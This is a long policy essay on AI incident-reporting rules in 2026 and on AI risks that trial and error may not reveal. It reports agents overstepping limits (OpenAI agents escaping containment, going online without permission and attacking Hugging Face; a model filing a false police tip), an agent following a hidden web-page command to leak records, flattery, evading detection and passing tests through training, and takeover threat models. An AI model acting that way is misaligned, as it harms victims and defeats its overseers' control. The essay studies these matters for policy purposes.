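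A task force can't impose a legal duty on private companies just by announcing it. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out that Trump did not indicate what authority the force would have, and that he has ruled out federal AI regulation. At its first official meeting, the force adopted a 120-day charter and discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

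Companies still have some reason to take the demand seriously. One of the task force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue a company for misrepresenting how safe its products are. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A company that hid an incident could well be investigated for deceiving customers or breaking another existing law, but not for ignoring the demand to report.

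The day after that first meeting, NIST published more precise guidance, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set or the operator's ability to oversee them. Such an event counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

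The word "uninstructed" excludes cases in which an attacker gives the agent its instructions. Suppose a criminal hides a command in a web page, and an agent that reads the page sends him a hospital's records. The agencies would treat the agent as following instructions, so this would not count as a control incident, although it may well be a cybersecurity incident. The distinction makes sense for engineers, because the two failures need different repairs. It matters much less to the patients, and a law that used the same definition to decide who must be told would not require anyone to tell them.

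The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want developers to meet their existing legal duties, share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), the co-founder of a security company, complains that the guidance leaves victims exposed. That is slightly unfair, since one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But the practices are voluntary, so victims can't insist that developers follow them.

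The tables compare the rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider | A serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | A national authority |
| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office |
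| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Super Intelligence Force | AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | The federal government and those affected |
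| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developers and testers of advanced agents, if they choose | A control incident or near miss | None | NIST and the NSA |

Both states also require developers to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Rule | Do near misses count? | Does anyone independent have to investigate? | What does the public learn? |
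|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No | No, the provider investigates | Nothing automatically |
| EU, general-purpose models | No | No | Nothing automatically |
| California's SB 53 | Only certain deception by a model | No | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only certain deception by a model | No | A yearly report from the state office |
| Super Intelligence Force | Unclear | No, though officials are considering independent checks | Whatever the company discloses |
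| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Yes | No, though they recommend using outside auditors | Whatever the company discloses |

### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems for days before OpenAI noticed, but California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses the case to show that a reporting law can miss an attack like this.

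Their conclusion is understandable, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only trigger that might have applied is deception. The agents did communicate in ways they weren't supposed to and got online without permission, and OpenAI was testing their hacking, not trying to make them deceive it. But someone would have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute both points. New York's law wasn't in force, but it uses the same definition, so the answer there would probably be the same.

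Europe did better, at least on notification. Article 73 didn't apply, because agents in a hacking test aren't a high-risk system under the Act. But the EU has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models, and OpenAI did notify the authorities. If the code's five-day limit applied, OpenAI had until about 25 July to report, since its staff connected the alert to the attack on 20 July. However, GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour only because OpenAI invited them.

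The attack was plainly a control incident under the federal definition. I think the unauthorised messages and internet use that an OpenAI team noticed in late May were too, because they broke limits the company had set and the definition doesn't require an outside victim. If OpenAI had reported them then, NIST and the NSA would have had a warning weeks before the attack. But the agencies didn't publish their definition until October, and developers still don't have to report warnings like these.

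### What the rules miss

Hugging Face, a large company, noticed the attack and announced it. The rules are even weaker when the victim doesn't know about the incident. Nobody died because of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the visa applications did no lasting damage. Neither would trigger the California law, but Anthropic told the police and the State Department anyway.

Ordinary injuries can escape reporting too. In the earlier example, a clinic's AI agent doubles a man's dose and permanently damages his kidneys. In California this is a critical safety incident only if the developer had lost control of the model, and an agent that makes a mistake while doing its job isn't obviously out of control. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit the definition. From July 2027, another California law will require companion chatbot companies to report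 each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but it won't require them to report deaths. The EU's wider definition includes deaths that an AI system indirectly led to, but somebody must first connect the death to the chatbot.

Harms that are small for each person escape reporting requirements almost everywhere. If a million people each lose ten dollars to frauds that a model made slightly more convincing, no single loss is serious, and no one sees all of them. Sidhu and colleagues note that one argument for requiring reports of all incidents, however minor, is that harms that look insignificant individually may be severe in aggregate.

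The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an incident, so they don't address slow detection. Once Anthropic had found the false police tip, it took nine days to tell the police. A 72-hour limit would have saved at most six days of the 81-day delay, even if the law had covered the tip. A developer that never searches its records can't miss the deadline. Both state laws also send reports to a state office, not to the victim, so the Australian agency might not have been told even if Anthropic had met the deadline.

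### From an event to a shared lesson

A better system has to start with what the reports are for. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gave three purposes: monitoring how AI causes harm in real use, coordinating the response to a major incident and then finding its cause, and spotting early signs of larger harms. These purposes need different reports, so a single form with a single deadline will serve at least one of them badly. Someone coordinating a response needs a few facts within hours, whereas an investigator needs a lot of detail and can wait for it. Early signs of larger harms appear only in a large collection of small events.

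One agent sent a hospital's patient records to a wrong address that happened not to exist. Probably no law today requires anyone to report this to a body that studies AI failures. GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses like this one, which Wei and Heim also count as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). GovAI would also cover incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use, where most of the agent failures of 2026 began. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would create a legal duty to report, modelled partly on aviation and civilian nuclear power, but only for incidents after deployment, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

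Somebody then has to notice the error. Developers' automatic monitors will catch some, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The hospital's staff may be the first to see the returned email, and they need somewhere to report it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and "citizen reports" from the public, journalists and watchdogs. When it surveyed existing collections, it found only two organisations actively gathering citizen reports.

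People can report an AI incident only if they know AI was involved. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the company running it. For example, agents could carry an identifier that a website's owner could look up. An agent trying to avoid detection might drop its identifier, so the developer would also need to record what its agents do online. With such tracing, Hugging Face might have been able to call OpenAI during the attack.

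The developer must also keep the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues want records of what users asked for, what the agent did, what permissions it had, who approved its use and what risks the approvers had considered. In the hospital case, these records could show whether the agent misread the address or an employee typed it wrongly and switched off the check that would have caught the mistake. These two failures would need different repairs.

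The first report can be short. CSET's *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes standard components that include the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected and the circumstances. It also proposes recording whether the harm can be repaired, how often it happens, and its "optionality", roughly whether the people affected could have avoided the system. Optionality is especially useful here because it separates users from bystanders.

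Existing forms don't always distinguish users from the people affected. The European Commission's template concentrates on users, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so a report might mention the hospital but not its patients. The OECD's common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria, covers a wider range of people. Its criteria include whether groups such as children were affected and whether the AI was the direct cause or one factor among several. The question about cause is more informative than the Commission's open question about what went wrong, but the developer may not know the answer in the first few days. Regulators could reasonably ask for the basic facts first and the cause later, as the Commission does.

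Even counting incidents requires a rule. Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications, which could be one incident or 20. Sidhu and colleagues list this kind of question as an open problem. I would prefer to count one cause as one incident and record separately how many times it happened and how many people it affected, since otherwise a single bug could look like many separate failures.

Few near misses deserve a full investigation. The one at the hospital might need only a phone call and a check of the logs. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Someone other than the developer should decide which ones qualify, because otherwise a company could avoid an investigation by rating its own failures as minor.

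GovAI would then require the developer to plan a repair, have somebody check that the developer carries it out, and share the lesson with the rest of the industry. At present, sharing is largely up to the companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it was unclear how much they used the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Hospitals aren't members, but if the lesson from the misdirected records is that agents shouldn't email files to unchecked addresses, other hospitals using such agents need to hear it at least as much as other AI companies do.

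### The case against broad duties

All this would cost money and produce many reports. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for misbehaviour by its models. If one in 10,000 contained something that might be a near miss, that would be about 48,000 cases. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take 12,000 hours, or about six people working for a year. Sending them all to the government unchecked would be worse, because this one search by one company would produce more reports than NASA receives from all of American aviation in five months.

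Serious cases could easily get lost among so many near misses. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a wide reporting duty burdens the authorities as well as the companies, particularly if people have to read each report. But this is a reason to sort near misses rather than exclude them. Developers could report the dangerous ones individually and send monthly totals for the rest. They already have to sort near misses if they want to learn from them.

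Reporting is also harder for small companies. A large developer can afford a team to handle reports, but a small company that puts a chatbot on a pharmacy's website may have no employee who knows how the model works. Both state laws avoid this problem by covering only frontier developers. A wider law could require only that small companies pass complaints on to their supplier.

Security is a more serious objection. Detailed reports could help criminals and competitors, and a government office holding hundreds of them would be an attractive target for foreign spies. For reasons like these, California exempts its reports from public-records requests. But the public doesn't need every technical detail, and the victim usually needs very few. OpenAI could have told the Australian agency which portal its agent had entered, and when, without revealing how it trains agents.

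Keeping the records needed to investigate incidents also puts users' privacy at risk. A company can't reconstruct what a chatbot told somebody unless it has kept the conversation, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes recover identities even from data that a company has tried to anonymise. A rule that made companies keep every conversation for years would therefore create a large risk for users. It would be better to keep most records briefly and preserve only those connected with a suspected incident, though some slow harms will then be impossible to reconstruct.

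The objections have less force against the narrow duty to tell a known victim. This duty requires no new office and produces few unhelpful reports, and the victim is best placed to limit the damage. A law could start with this duty, then require more reporting to government as agencies learn to handle the reports.

### Candour and accountability

Companies might report more if they had less reason to fear that others will use a candid report against them, a danger Hoefer describes. Aviation dealt with this by not punishing pilots for most honest mistakes they report. GovAI recommends trial schemes that would give AI developers a similar "safe harbour" for candid, early reports.

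A calculation with invented numbers shows why this may be necessary. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that outsiders have a 10 percent chance of finding out about. Reporting it would cost the company $5 million in fines and claims. Hiding it would cost $30 million if it came out, so the expected cost of hiding it is $3 million, and a company that cared only about money would not report it.

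The government could change this with a safe harbour that cuts the cost of an honest report to below $3 million. It could also raise the cost of being caught to more than $50 million, or raise the chance of discovery to above one in six by tracing agents and sending in auditors. These alternatives don't require victims to give anything up, but they are weak at present. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, and a 10 percent chance of paying it is an expected cost of only $100,000.

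The Trump administration seems to have moved from threats towards protection within a month. In October, its task force warned that it would not tolerate late reports. In November, the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Other accounts of the same meeting differ on whom the relief would protect. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes it as relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* mentions encouraging operators of critical infrastructure to come forward without fear of legal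 consequences.

Whether leniency is justified depends on which account is right. A hospital that had reasonable defences and lost to a better attacker is a victim, and there is a good case for not punishing it when it asks for help. But a developer whose own agent attacked the hospital has few reasons to contain the next agent properly, and fear of being held responsible is one of them.

The conflict is easier to manage if the law treats the report and the facts separately. The United States already does this in medicine. A 2005 law lets hospitals send analyses of their mistakes to approved safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't use those analyses as evidence, but they can still obtain their own medical records. An AI law could likewise protect a company's analysis of why an agent failed but not the logs of what the agent did. Engineers could then write frankly about a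 bad decision, and the man with damaged kidneys could still prove that the agent had doubled his dose.

A company should lose the protection if it reports late, conceals something important or fails to make a repair it promised. As in aviation, the protection shouldn't cover crimes, so a developer that knowingly runs an unsafe test shouldn't escape prosecution by reporting it. Wei and Heim examine nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discuss whether a regulator or another agency should receive the reports, a choice that seems particularly important here. Developers could report near misses in confidence to a body that, like NASA, has no power to punish them, and report serious incidents to a regulator.

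A confidential system still leaves the public relying on summaries. An anonymised report that "a model submitted false information to a police force" would help other developers, but the people of Philadelphia couldn't tell it was about their police. Bystanders can't judge whether the arrangement is fair if they never learn which companies keep failing. It would be reasonable to publish the names of companies involved in serious incidents after a fixed delay, say 90 days, and to keep only near misses anonymous.

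A government should be very reluctant to take away a victim's right to compensation, whatever it does about its own fines. If a safe harbour blocked claims by people an agent had injured, they would bear the losses while others got most of the benefit from the lesson. A government that wants to encourage candour can give up its own penalties, or pay the victims from a fund to which all developers contribute.

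## Which AI risks cannot be learned about by trial and error?

Incident reports help with failures that people notice, survive and can repair. Some AI risks may not be like that. A failure could be so severe that nobody is left to learn from it. A harm could build up without producing an incident, or a change could be irreversible. AI systems could also develop so fast that people learn each lesson too late to use it.

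### Failures nobody recovers from

The philosopher Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft affects one person, who recovers, while a genocide destroys a whole people. An existential risk threatens everyone and allows no recovery. It could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. Bostrom doesn't count a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

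People learned to manage epidemics and industrial accidents by living through many of them. Bostrom argues that this can't work for existential risks, because nobody gets a second attempt. Society has to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk, since people have to decide based on what they know at the time. He grants that we can learn something in advance about a risk that has milder versions, as when small meteors help scientists estimate the danger from large ones, but he thinks most serious existential risks have none.

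Researchers disagree about whether people can learn about the danger from advanced AI by trial and error. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the decisive attempt to make AI safe differs from all earlier ones. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online discussion, quotes the main steps of their case. In their account, AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, but a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would succeed if it tried. Developers can test their methods only before AI reaches that point, but the methods have to work afterward.

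Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up. His good behaviour there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, must succeed on the first "critical" try. But he says researchers can learn from experiments and failures before then.

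An alignment researcher in the online discussion similarly argues that many Bobs will work as interns, managers and perhaps mayors before anyone could make one a dictator. For the last Bob to surprise us, all the earlier ones would have had to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expects visible failures of increasing size, but adds that people might explain them away, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

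Others answer that a capable AI has good reason to behave well until it could misbehave successfully, so the most dangerous system might have the cleanest record. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against this, because agents attacked real systems long before they could have taken over anything. However, those agents did little to hide their goals, so we can learn less from them about agents that would hide theirs.

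A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls the book's central thesis unproven. It identifies three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third question is the most relevant to learning by trial and error.

### How much must each failure teach?

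Suppose each release of a new AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing a failure nobody recovers from. The chance of getting through 50 releases without such a failure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. If the lessons from each release instead halve the risk of the next, the risks are 1 percent, 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on, and the total risk stays below 2 percent however many releases follow.

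| How the risk changes with each release | Chance of an unrecoverable failure within 50 releases |
|---|---|
| Halves | 2% |
| Falls by a twentieth | 17% |
| Stays at 1% | 39% |
| Rises by a twentieth | 88% |

The last row would apply if systems became dangerous slightly faster than developers learned to control them. Nobody could tell from a few releases whether the risk was rising or falling by 5% with each release, but after 50 releases the difference would be enormous.

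A clean record wouldn't prove that the risk is low either. If each release carried a 1 percent risk of disaster, 50 releases would still be more likely than not to pass without one. By the method Kalra and Paddock used for self-driving cars, it would take about 300 releases without disaster to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was no higher than 1 percent. Morone and Woodhouse found the same problem with nuclear power in *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), a study of how the United States regulated dangerous technologies. Regulators set a safety goal so strict that 100 reactors would have to run for hundreds of years to show that they met it.

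The evidence therefore has to come from smaller failures, which help only if they share causes with the large one. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) gives several reasons why they might not. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards programmers when fewer error messages appear on his dashboard. The programmers stop the software from producing them, so it fails silently and the customers are no better off.

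Wentworth thinks training on human feedback has the same flaw, because it removes some faults and makes others harder to notice. OpenAI caught GPT-4o's flattery within days of launch, but a fault that pleased everyone could last much longer.

Hidden faults make disaster more likely over many releases. Suppose nine-tenths of the original 1 percent risk comes from faults that cause smaller failures first, and the lessons from each release halve this part. The other 0.1 percent comes from faults that give no early sign, so it never falls. By the fifth release, these hidden faults account for most of the remaining risk. The chance of disaster within 50 releases is about 7 percent, instead of the 2 percent it would be if lessons halved the whole risk each time. Within 200 releases it is about 20 percent, even though visible failures would have become very rare.

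People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly and the plans spread around the world, but nobody has asked whether it can easily be turned into a bomb, so no test reveals the danger.

Wentworth advises safety researchers to concentrate on cases where learning from failure doesn't work, because humanity will probably survive the others anyway. He doesn't claim that such cases are inevitable. Many cases fall in between, since researchers can often test part of a problem that they can't test directly. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply from 2025, considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully work towards one that fully accepts correction. It still describes attempts to build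 a superintelligence of that kind as reckless and likely to fail.

Christiano is probably right that small failures can teach us a lot, but that isn't enough to support the developers' argument for iterative deployment when the possible failure is unrecoverable. On the numbers above, the total risk stays near 2 percent only if small failures give warning of nearly every way the unrecoverable one could happen.

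### Harms that never become an incident

American farmers began using arsenic-based insecticides in the 1860s. Their crops improved, which seemed a good reason to keep spraying. By the 1920s, according to Morone and Woodhouse, the soil in some orchards contained up to 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than 40 times the natural level, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. There had been warnings since at least 1891, but farmers saw the benefit every autumn, decades before the damage became obvious.

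AI could weaken people's skills long before an incident revealed the loss. Suppose doctors who rely on an AI system become 1 percent worse each year at spotting its mistakes. After 20 years they would have lost about 18 percent of that ability, but the hospital would have had nothing to report in any single year. Patients might do better throughout, provided the AI kept improving. The loss would become obvious only when the system was badly wrong or stopped working.

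Harms like this are hard to find by collecting incidents, however good the reporting law is. To detect them, a hospital would have to test a sample of doctors working without the AI before introducing it, repeat the test every year, and compare the results with those from hospitals that hadn't yet adopted it. It would need to start early, because once every hospital uses the system, there will be no comparison group.

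Society can still learn something about such harms by trial and error. Morone and Woodhouse expected trial and error to have failed with pesticides, and were surprised by how well it had worked. Beekeepers noticed their bees dying, people complained about residues on fruit, and manufacturers gradually moved to chemicals that broke down faster. Long delays slowed the learning but didn't prevent it, though people were still being exposed in the meantime. Persuasive evidence against DDT took about 25 years to build up, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer.

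Wentworth uses leaded petrol to suggest that a slow harm could also be very large. Lead made engines run more smoothly, but it also made people more stupid and aggressive, a harm that no laboratory test of the petrol would have revealed. He also quotes Christiano's argument that a campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate. It can't use the same method to learn how to help him decide whether her election would lead to the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure success soon enough.

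Christiano imagines AI making institutions steadily better at whatever they can measure. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. Over time, people would lose their influence over events, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. Bostrom also counts some gradual but irreversible losses of what people value as existential risks. Christiano's scenario is speculative, but reporting systems probably wouldn't detect it, because every organisation's own figures would be improving.

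### Changes nobody can take back

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and six months later a researcher finds a cheap way to make the model help with designing a dangerous virus. The company can warn people and change its next model, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. What it learns may make later models safer but do little to reduce the danger from this one. In the earlier two-period example, a full release changed from a gain of 6 to a loss of 6 when the harm continued after withdrawal.

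Some of a model's danger may also appear only after its release. Morone and Woodhouse cite a 1985 study which found that most of the warming expected from some gases already in the atmosphere had probably not happened yet. By the time people could observe the warming, they would already have committed themselves to more. Similarly, after a model's weights are published, other people can keep adding tools to it and training it further. A test before publication covers only what the testers can make the model do at the time.

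Developers can reduce this risk by offering a model through their own computers for some months before deciding whether to publish its weights. During that time, they can pay skilled people to try to remove its safeguards, and they can still withdraw the model, which they can't do once the weights are public. This testing won't find every problem.

Permanence can also be useful. Outside researchers can study a published model closely, and a hospital can keep using a version it has tested without worrying that the company will change or withdraw it. These are good reasons to publish the weights of models whose worst plausible misuse would be tolerable, but much weaker reasons to publish those of a model that could help start an epidemic.

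Entrenched use is harder to recognise as irreversible, since every step towards it can look easy to undo. For example, a benefits office might give its caseworkers' jobs to an AI agent. Five years later, it could find that the caseworkers have left, the college has closed its training course, and only the agent can interpret the records. The office could still switch the agent off, but then it couldn't pay anyone's benefits.

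*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, says that Collingridge's conflict between understanding a technology and still being able to control it is more severe in some cases than in others. Societies have tended to manage risks better when they understood how the harm would arise, even if the technology was new. The benefits office could act without waiting for a disaster, because it is easy to see how losing all its caseworkers could cause one. It could keep some of them and have them run the office without the agent for one week a year. But this costs money every year, and it would look like waste until the office needed it.

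### Systems that change faster than institutions

A learning loop can easily take a year if it includes an investigation and a new rule. If a measure of AI capability doubles every D months and the loop takes L months, the measure grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If the loop from failure to rule takes 12 months and scores double every four months, a rule based on one system's failure would apply to a system that scored eight times as high (2³).

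The four-month figure comes from estimates of METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book took it to be quadrupling every year, which would make the factor four rather than eight. The horizon also grows during delays within the loop. If it doubles every four months, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 in the 84 days between OpenAI's agent entering the Medicare portal and the company telling the agency.

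These factors don't measure danger. A model that can work on its own for eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as harmful, and the old safeguards may still work on it. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the trend may not last. Some repairs take only days, and some lessons, such as not letting agents delete backups, still apply to later models.

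The comparison is most useful for rules that depend on what a system can do, such as a rule requiring a certain test before release. A model eight times further along may pass that test without being safe, or detect that it is being tested. A steady average doubling time would also be a poor guide to a sudden jump. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a path on which progress stays gradual and predictable until AI can do research by itself, and then jumps to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it.

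Governments can't easily make investigations eight times faster, but they could delay the next large increase in capability or access until the investigation of the last serious failure is finished. The delay would be expensive, but it would at least let the lesson apply to a system similar to the one that failed.

### Guarding against the worst first

Morone and Woodhouse asked why dangerous civilian technologies had not yet caused a catastrophe in the United States. They thought luck was part of the answer, and that some harm might still come. But they also found that regulators had often sensibly combined precautions with learning.

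In their view, ordinary trial and error works when mistakes have bearable effects and people find out about them reasonably soon. If either condition is missing, society should change the situation until trial and error is safe enough to use, rather than rely on analysis alone, because analysts rarely have enough information.

| What prevents learning | Morone and Woodhouse's remedy | A possible use for AI |
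|---|---|---|
| A mistake could be catastrophic | Protect against the worst result, then experiment | Test agents on computers with no route to the internet |
| Results take too long | Try several alternatives at once | Give different towns different rules for AI tutors |
| The cause is unclear | Control other influences, for example with pilot schemes | Compare hospitals that adopt a system now with similar ones that adopt it later |

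The remedy for slow results is the weakest of these. Testing five kinds of AI tutor at once finds the best one sooner, but the effects on children take just as long to appear.

One example of guarding against the worst outcomes is research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists move genes from one organism to another. In the 1970s, scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment. For the rest, it required secure laboratories and organisms that were unlikely to survive outside them, with stricter rules for riskier work. Researchers then tested some of the worst possibilities. As the results were reassuring, the agency gradually relaxed the rules, eventually dropping all the bans and most other requirements.

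Unlike ordinary iterative deployment, this approach sets strict limits before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is. The institutes started with such limits and relaxed them when evidence allowed. A developer that starts with a wide release and adds safeguards after each incident does the opposite. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large harms in advance, so his view is closer to Morone and Woodhouse's than it first appears, though they say more about how to do this.

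AI is a harder case than recombinant DNA. Morone and Woodhouse admit that the genetic experiments were unusually easy to contain and test. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their containment, which bacteria don't try to do. Containment must also work the first time it is really needed, so Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies to it as well as to the AI.

Nuclear power is a useful warning. Early American reactors were small enough that regulators expected a strong building to contain the effects of even a serious accident. By the mid-1960s, companies were building much larger reactors, and regulators could no longer count on the building, so they turned to preventing meltdowns. Research into how a melting core behaves then stopped, on the argument that meltdowns weren't going to happen, and twenty years later regulators still didn't know what one would do.

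AI developers could make both mistakes. A method of confining today's agents may not confine much more capable ones, so developers would have to retest it as the agents improve. They should also keep studying what happens when confinement fails, even if they believe it won't. Anthropic's simulations of the summer's incidents are one safe way to study this.

If nobody can contain a danger, Morone and Woodhouse's safest option is to ban the technology that creates it. They also describe weaker measures, such as banning some uses or limiting the technology's scale. Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence banned. Someone who thinks they are too pessimistic could still accept narrower limits, such as not publishing the weights of the most capable models. No calculation can determine exactly where those limits should be. Morone and Woodhouse found that even experts who agreed about the facts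 disagreed about how much safety was worth paying for, and they considered that a political judgement.

### Have warnings changed what people do?

Warnings sometimes lead to action before anyone is hurt. In the 1970s, scientists calculated that gases from aerosol cans might damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most such aerosols without direct evidence of harm. But aerosols were easy to give up, and the country kept using similar chemicals in refrigerators and solvents. By the mid-1980s, Morone and Woodhouse report, the world was releasing as much ozone-damaging gas as it had at the height of the aerosol controversy.

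The warning about climate change had even less effect. In late 1983, a report from the US National Academy of Sciences favored reducing the uncertainty before acting, while one from the Environmental Protection Agency favored acting soon despite it. The Reagan administration quickly disavowed the agency's report. When Morone and Woodhouse were writing, no country had done anything beyond research.

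AI is probably closer to the climate case, because so many people and companies already depend on it. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work and tightened their controls after the incidents of 2026, but they mostly repaired the faults they had found.

One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests that before developers move on to more capable models, their present ones should have a failure rate close to zero on safety tests of things they can already do. Another replies that trying to drive failures to zero carries a danger, because every fall in the rate will look like progress. A low failure rate is better than a high one, but a company may have achieved it by training the model to pass the test.

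A failed prediction might be a better warning than a failure rate, because the two sides disagree about whether lessons from one system apply to the next. Suppose a company finds that its agents try to escape the test environment in 4 percent of tests, and a fix cuts this to 0.1 percent. Before testing its next model, the company publishes a prediction that the same method will keep the rate below 0.2 percent. If the new model tries to escape in 2 percent of tests, what the company learned from the first model did not apply to the new one. The company should then be much less confident in its safeguards against failures that are too dangerous to test.

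For this to work, the company must keep some tests out of training so that the model doesn't just learn to pass them. It should also check its monitoring on models deliberately trained to hide what they are doing. A good result wouldn't prove that the method would work on a superintelligence. But if the company had stated beforehand what result would make it stop, a bad result would be hard to dismiss.
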